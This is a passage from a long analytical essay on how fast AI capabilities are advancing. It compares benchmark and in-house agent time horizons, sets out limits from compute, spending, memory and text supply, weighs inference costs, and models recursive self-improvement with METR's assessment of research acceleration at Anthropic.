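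Naam compares these internal horizons with the ones that benchmarks would predict. METR has not measured every recent model, so he converts the model's ECI score into a horizon with Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five points per doubling. In symbols,

h = h₀ · 2^((E − E₀)/5),

where E is the model's ECI score, and E₀ and h₀ are the score and the horizon of a model that METR has measured. In September this gave him 80% horizons of around 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is about one and a half doublings, or seven ECI points.

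Naam then divides by the internal horizon of 15 minutes. Four hours is 16 times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario's prediction for July 2026, about 11 hours, is 44 times as long. In November he repeated the calculation with OpenAI's newer data and with Google's, and got larger ratios.

| Predicted 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI, same model | 33 | 41 |
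| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the ECI, frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row shows his estimates of the internal horizons, since 26.7 hours divided by 133 is 12 minutes, and divided by 177 is 9 minutes.

The top row is the fairest test of whether benchmark results carry over, because it holds the model fixed. The bottom row is four times as high, presumably because it compares the strongest model on the index with work that staff did partly with weaker ones. It instead measures how far wrong a forecaster would go by taking the frontier score to describe daily work.

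Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's and that some discrepancy is to be expected, but he thinks this one is too large to dismiss.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam's November essay lists three objections to his comparison: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

The objection to the ECI has some merit. In September he estimated 11 hours for Astra, and in November he estimated 26.7 hours for the 1 September frontier, more than twice as long, though the models should be close together. Direct measurement gives a smaller gap: METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours, 12 times OpenAI's 15 minutes. That compares one company's model with another company's staff, so it is no cleaner than the ECI, but it suggests that a good part of the 33-fold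 gap comes from the conversion, though a factor of 12 would still be large.

If Anthropic's models are much better than OpenAI's, AI is further along at real work than OpenAI's data suggest. But that can't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at OpenAI than their own benchmark scores predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he complains, the company has not released any of comparable detail. In September he did cite an Anthropic chart in which its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

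Impossible requests could account for a noticeable part of the gap, but probably not most of it. METR can drop a flawed task from its suite, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to use a machine it can't access. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could complete more than 80% of them. The share must have been lower for short tasks, because agents completed 86% of those, so at most 14% were impossible. If one request in ten was impossible at every length, excluding those requests would raise the estimated 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 26 and reduce a ratio of 33 to about 20.

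The human times may matter more than any of these. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, who already knows the code, a task estimated at one hour could take the contractors METR timed several hours. A tenfold difference, like the one between METR's staff and its contractors on some tasks, would alone reduce 33 to about 3.

These corrections overlap, and nobody has measured most of them. Agents do seem to manage shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks, but a factor of 33 appears to overstate how much worse they are at the same kind of job. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A classifier may miss some of these mistakes, which would instead make the gap look smaller than it is.

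### Whether the gap is growing

The trend is better evidence than the level, because constant errors don't affect it. Naam argues that the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or the extended METR trend predicts.

The March and October figures support him at that success rate. The estimated 80% horizon grew from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 43 minutes.

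At 50% success, the same data suggest nearly the opposite. The estimated horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks. This result barely depends on the fitted curve. In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). The task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months.

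Usefulness grew more slowly than benchmark horizons if a useful agent must rarely fail, but not if it only needs to succeed about half the time. The stall at the 80% success rate may not last, since METR's 80% horizon also stalled in late 2025 and then jumped. Impossible requests would also make progress look slower than it was. If they made up a tenth of the total, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks grew 1.7-fold instead of 1.3-fold, which is still slow.

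Changes in what people delegate could bias the trend either way. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff now hand over harder problems of the same length, and overstate it if staff have learned which jobs agents are good at. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, which would be more useful than another few months of the current data.

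### From more activity to more output

A success rate per task does not measure how much more work people get done. METR tried to measure this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an experiment in which participants had eight working hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

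This is good evidence that a better model can make a person more productive. But the task had a single goal that could be measured in time, which makes it more like a benchmark than like most jobs. The pilot also compared two models without comparing either to working unaided.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that, outside the laboratories, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap could arise even if AI is as good at real code as at test code. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, but the rest of the work, such as planning, testing and approval, takes as long as before. If coding was originally about 36% of the work, releases would rise by 30%. Further gains in coding speed would help less and less, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

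He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) reached 2.09 times their baseline under a company mandate. That is a large increase, but a pull request is an intermediate product, and a mandate may encourage people to submit more of them. Kirgis and colleagues looked at finished research, and the original authors rejected the projects that AI systems had run.

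Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Over roughly the past year, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Both figures can be right, because someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. But the productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge how long a job would have taken without AI. Even the measured speed-up may not extend to all work. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's finding of a doubled pace applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

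OpenAI is fairly cautious about its own activity figures. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts. Some of its smaller observations are more persuasive. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance drop during 2026, and one stopped holding them, evidently because researchers needed less help from colleagues.

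In a survey of 101 research staff, OpenAI also asked what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute, even though the agents' unaided 80% horizon was only 12 minutes. An agent that a researcher steers can evidently be very useful long before it works reliably by itself, so the unaided 80% horizon is also a poor measure of usefulness.

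### Why tests and work come apart

Real tasks often lack the complete description that benchmark tasks come with. Lee observes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals can change. Even when the work is complete, people may disagree about whether it is any good. An agent that solves the problem as written may still fail because the researcher wanted something else.

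Models can also fail because they lack context. An experienced employee knows why a strange line of code is there and which colleague will object to removing it. Hardly any of this is written down, so a stronger model can't necessarily work it out. METR's contractors also lacked such knowledge, so they are a fair comparison for a model on METR's tasks but don't represent the experienced employees it would assist at work.

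Somebody also has to check the agent's work. Suppose that review takes a fifth of the time that doing the work would, and that a person redoes whatever fails. Delegation then saves 3% of the person's time at a 23% success rate and 26% at a 46% success rate. The success rate doubled, as it did for OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, but the saving grew almost ninefold. If review takes half as long as the work, delegation wastes time at both success rates. Usefulness can therefore lag behind a benchmark for a long time and then overtake it, and when this happens depends on how easily people can spot mistakes.

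The choice of benchmark tasks also introduces bias. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work, and credits METR with trying to correct it through the newer evaluations by Kinniment and colleagues. Results on judgment were poorer in those evaluations, as one would expect from such a bias.

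Developers face the same constraint when they train models, since reinforcement learning also needs answers that a program can mark. Training and testing may therefore favour the same part of the work, and scores there can rise quickly without any cheating. How much this matters depends on transfer, meaning how far skills learned on one kind of task help with another. In Asterisk's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra proposes transfer as a test between her view and that of an opponent who thinks the outside world limits the speed of AI development. She asks how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulated environments, carries over to messier tasks like booking flights. If it carries over well, performance at work should catch up some time after models solve the benchmarks. If it doesn't, developers will have to collect data or build environments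 for each kind of messy work, and progress there will depend on how much they can afford to spend.

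## Whether compute, money and data can keep growing

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on AI forecasting, argues that AI progress is linear rather than exponential because returns to compute are logarithmic and developers have increased compute exponentially. On this view, performance rises by about the same amount each year, and progress slows only as much as resource growth does. Nesov grants that METR's time horizon looks at least exponential, but thinks most other benchmarks fit a straight line better.

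The pace of progress from compute then depends on how many tenfold increases in compute developers add each year. If compute grows fivefold each year, they add 0.70 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 5). If it doubles each year, they add 0.30, and the pace of progress from compute is 57% lower. The table applies the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to several growth rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Tenfold steps per year | Yearly fall in removable loss | Years to halve removable loss |
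|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.70 | 25% | 2.4 |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 15% | 4.3 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 12% | 5.6 |
| 1.4 times | 0.15 | 6% | 11 |

The last row is roughly what a constant budget would buy if computation became 30% cheaper each year, the estimate that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses for AI chips. Nesov expects that once spending stops rising, progress will slow towards a pace set by falling chip prices, and suggests a threefold slowdown some time after 2029 to 2032. Improvement that recently took two and a half years would then take about eight.

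Overall progress would slow by less than the table implies, because methods improve too. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the best models would have improved at about half their actual pace without growth in training compute. A drop in compute growth from 5 times to 2 times a year would then slow overall progress by a little under 30%, if methods kept improving as before. Methods might improve more slowly, though, because researchers also need compute to test new ones.

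### Training runs are outgrowing the supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The supply of chips is growing much more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this rate has held since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

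Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in the chip supply, that explains 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute. The remaining factor of about 1.4 must come mostly from the largest runs using a growing share of chips.

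Neither the lengthening of training runs nor the rise in the leading laboratories' share of chips can continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Without longer runs, training compute would grow only about 3.6 times a year unless developers added chips faster. The leading laboratories' share of chips can still rise, because they used less than half of all AI compute in May 2026. Once that share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If the supply keeps growing at its current 2.5 times a year, progress from increasing training compute would be 43% slower than it has been since 2020.

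OpenAI's plans imply that its data-centre capacity will grow slightly more slowly. It had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's capacity will grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from 3 between 2023 and 2025. Its computing power will grow faster than its capacity in gigawatts because newer chips do more computation per watt.

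Nobody outside the companies can check whether the newest training runs are still on the old trend. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### How long companies can keep spending more

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, 77% more spending buys about 2.5 times as much new compute, which matches the growth in chip sales. The match is rough because these companies also spend on buildings and on things unrelated to AI, but it suggests that more than half of the growth in compute comes from bigger budgets and the rest from better chips.

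Keeping up that pace would take about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $4 trillion in 2029. The 2029 figure is more than a tenth of the current annual output of the American economy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on track in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds that cash, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

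Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. After studying Anthropic's expansion in August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about $38 billion to build, so OpenAI's extra 10 gigawatts would need about $380 billion up front. OpenAI can avoid paying all of this itself by renting from companies that own the buildings and chips. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

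Spending can keep growing if revenue does. OpenAI has argued that compute produces better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. Its charts show both compute and revenue tripling each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord replies that this would make revenue proportional to compute, a power law with an exponent of almost exactly 1, whereas the exponent for loss is about 0.05. He finds it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and he doubts that ten times the compute in one year would have brought ten times the revenue. If he is right, buying compute faster won't by itself generate the money to buy more, and growth in compute will slow whenever customers or investors become more cautious, which resource estimates can't predict.

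### Power, memory and building time

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power needed for the largest training runs more than doubles each year and is on course to reach several gigawatts by 2030. But according to analyses in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less. Planned capacity still far exceeds what has been built. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, is due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029 but had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026.

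Memory has been a tighter constraint. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

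A memory shortage affects long tasks most, because a model has to keep its working record of the task in memory while it runs. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that a shortage would come soon if the trends continued, particularly for agents working with long texts. Frontier models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. However, *The finances of AI* later estimated that the memory shipped by the end of 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models. Over the next year or two, a memory shortage therefore seems more likely to limit use of the best models than to stop developers from training them.

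Building time could slow growth even if no resource runs out. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that lead times lengthen as projects get larger. If investors will pay for a tenfold expansion each time the previous one succeeds, compute grows tenfold a year when each expansion takes one year, but only 3.2 times a year when each takes two.

### The stock of human text

Money can buy more chips and power stations, but it can't quickly increase the supply of human-written text. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source that draws on Epoch AI's research, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032.

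A rough calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule gives a date inside that range. They trained their model Chinchilla on 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 54 times as many as Grok 4. If compute grows 5 times a year from Grok 4's level, developers will reach that amount in two and a half years, around the start of 2028. If it grows only 2.5 times a year, the shortage of text will come later, after nearly four and a half years.

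The date when the stock of text will run out is very uncertain. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, which uses up the stock sooner, while reusing text or generating new material makes it last longer. Reinforcement learning, which takes a growing share of compute, requires tasks and checkers rather than more web pages, so running out of text would end only one way of using compute. Ord suggests that developers might sensibly divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2, and expects the pre-training share to shrink as good text runs out.

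### Cheaper results and dearer records

Even if the inputs keep growing, better models could become too expensive to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens used by the lowest price available at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover AIME, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability-adjusted price index from the list prices of hundreds of models from January 2025 to July 2026.

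| Study | What it tracks | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given GPQA Diamond score | 5.3 times cheaper (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given AIME score | 11.7 times cheaper (5 to 26) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given SWE-bench Verified score | 4.7 times cheaper (0.7 to 32) |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7 times cheaper (1.1 to 2.4) |
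| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of the best score so far | 3 to 18 times dearer |

The first three rows use models that beat all earlier ones on either price or score. The SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall.

Setting a new record can become more expensive even as matching an old result becomes cheaper. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate. The effect was much smaller for AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending on inference thus explains much of the progress on some tests but little on others.

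Zhu's price index fell by 40% a year, a much slower decline than the others. Hardly any of the decline came from companies cutting the prices of existing models, which fell by 7% a year. New models launched at prices close to those of weaker models. The index therefore fell in steps, and half of the decline happened in two months of 2025. It did not fall at all from January to July 2026.

Zhu's index covers all models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best bargains. That difference can't fully explain the gap between their estimates, because the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability in Zhu's data also became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper a year. A price per token also misses savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one point in time and withdrew an earlier result. Epoch AI estimated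 in September 2026 that AI was becoming 13 times cheaper a year. According to Zhu, the underlying study follows the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models and settings, and Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test its result. Prices for fixed results have clearly fallen, but list prices had stalled by 2026, which weakens the case for extrapolating a tenfold yearly fall.

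### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the time that task takes a person. He asks whether this hourly cost is rising, which would mean that the cost of running agents is growing faster than their time horizons.

METR's total spending can't be used to answer the question, because METR runs each model until the results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a METR chart of time horizon against token cost to find where each model's cost per hour of time horizon is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, cost rises proportionally faster than the time horizon.

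| Worker | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 |
| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its results level off | $13 |
| GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 on two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so each success costs at least twice as much as a single attempt. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord takes as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He compares the leading agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but not what is practical.

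This evidence is limited because the chart covers only a few models and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high. In the later discussion thread, Ord himself called it weak evidence of a noisy trend. The record costs in Gundlach and colleagues' study also don't show whether costs are rising faster than the horizon. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year, which falls within their range of 3 to 18 times for the rise in costs.

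Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. The same capability then gets very roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, because smaller models learn from larger ones, engineers serve them more efficiently, and chips improve. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens cost nearly three times as much. Zhu's method would miss this kind of saving.

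The reply also questions Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, using 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the chart has few data points. Better training recipes may also have improved the returns since then.

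On costs, the two positions are mostly compatible, since Ord considers the price of a capability when it first appears and Epoch AI considers how that price then changes. At the rates in the reply, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the human engineer's $120 in six to eight months. That wait is short, but it would grow by four or five months a year if the initial hourly cost at each new horizon doubled every year. Practical use would then fall further behind the METR trend, as Ord predicts, even though every capability quickly became affordable. The wait would grow faster still if prices fell more slowly than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI allows for this, because small models may have a minimum useful size and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

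### Ord's forecast of slowing from 2027

In February 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with only a little in 2026. He thought developers could still increase the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again beyond that. He also thought new data centres would help for a while. After that, he expected the boost that scaling has given AI progress since 2020 to fall by about half, though he didn't rule out a new way of using compute that would restore it.

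His timing fits the limits on training time, spare cash and good text fairly well, though none of them implies a sudden stop.

Gains in capability had not visibly slowed by late 2026. In Epoch AI's November figures, the best ECI score was still rising by 14 points a year, which is compatible with Ord's forecast because he expected little slowing before 2027. Even from 2027, time horizons may be a poor test of the forecast, because they could keep doubling for some time through higher spending per task.

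## Whether AI-run research offsets diminishing returns

If growth in compute slows after 2027, as Ord expects, better methods will have to supply more of the progress. So far people have found those methods, and keeping up the pace has taken more and more researchers. AI systems that do research could provide the extra effort. Better software would make these systems more numerous and more capable, and they would then improve the software again. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, can offset diminishing returns only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

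### When better software speeds up its own growth

Optimists and sceptics use the same model, an extended version of the equation that describes falling research productivity in the chip industry:

growth rate of A = k · S^λ · A^(−β).

A is the quality of AI software, which doubles when a given result takes half as much compute. S is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice the effort improves software twice as fast, lower if researchers duplicate one another's work, and higher if they make one another more productive. As before, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

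As long as people do the research, S depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, this factor is 0.76 if λ is 1.4 and 1.23 if λ is 0.7. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes four months.

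| Doubling of A | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Third | 2.3 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 1.3 | 4 | 9.2 |
| Tenth | 0.3 | 4 | 26.0 |
| All ten together | 15.5 | 40 | 121 |

At λ = 1.4, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 16.5 months. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so the equation would have to stop holding before then, though perhaps only after a great deal of progress. At λ = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion in this model, although I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better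 machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

A one-time speed-up works differently. Suppose that people do the research, their numbers grow steadily, λ and β are both 1, and a new tool permanently doubles what each person gets done. Software at first improves twice as fast, but new ideas also become harder to find sooner, and the growth rate drifts back to its old level. Software ends up twice as good as it would have been without the tool. If it normally triples in quality every year, the tool puts it about seven and a half months ahead.

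Evidence that AI research has doubled its pace does not yet show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The tools have to keep improving for the pace to stay doubled.

### The compute that experiments need

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to come up with them. One simple way to include this is to write

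S = L^a · E^(1 − a),

where L is AI labour, E is the compute for experiments and a is the weight of labour. If E stays fixed while L grows with A, growth speeds up only if λa is greater than β. With λ = 1.4 and β = 1, labour needs a weight of more than 71%. At 50%, λa is 0.7, and the explosive column of the table turns into the one that slows down.

A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so spending shares give a rough estimate of a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight and λ = 1.4, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last. But the share comes from a time when people did nearly all the research, and the right figure for AI labour could be quite different.

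The formula may overstate the effect of extra labour, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for missing compute. If every idea takes a fixed number of experiments, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their findings were inconclusive. On the other hand, better researchers waste fewer experiments, and more efficient software reduces the compute an experiment needs, unless researchers have to run the experiment at full scale.

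### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how the loop works in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They were equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

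For its main estimate, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI grew before and after October 2025. Press accounts give different ranges for the result because METR reported several.

| What the figure describes | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Growth in the scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
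| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error in one version of the analysis. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a range of 1.3 to 3 as the uncertainty on the headline figure. That range also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, so it is the better one to quote, but it is a judgement and not a calculated confidence interval.

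The figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two interpretations of it. Either Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

Much of the evidence also comes from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That would fit the ECI, on which the best public score was still rising at about its old rate in November.

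METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, which means AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Researchers still ran the work and used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

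The 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. If individual productivity did rise 12-fold and progress became 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of productivity sped up progress by only about 15%, roughly as expected if progress is limited mostly by experiments rather than by people's work.

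METR said its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating more research tasks could also speed up progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this judgment and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment.

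Readers can't check most of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations very uncertain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% share, although the figure of 1.9 comes with a described method.

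### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's statements became steadily less cautious during 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on these risks and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose size and wording made it weak evidence.

In June, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than the code it replaces.

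In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private report's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it obscured how close the estimate was to 2.

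The difference mattered because Anthropic has promised to watch for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Later estimates were also somewhat below METR's. Anthropic's system card, or technical report, for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy.

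The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software quality) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling at one company is well short of that, and benchmark points are a different measure, but the doubling came early enough to make the forecasts look low.

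### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his co-authors estimate whether the current loop could sustain itself. In their model, the strength of the loop is a product of three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself when the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is how fast software improves divided by how fast research effort grows (equal to λ/β when both grow steadily);
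- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point;
- the number of ECI points gained from better software.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because published estimates suggest that both software quality and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. It estimates the effect of software on capability from the slope of ECI scores against compute, assuming that doubling software quality raises capability as much as doubling compute. That slope implies a gain of about 4.5 points per doubling. Research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points to keep software improving at a constant rate, which the paper approximates as a 15% increase in effort per point.

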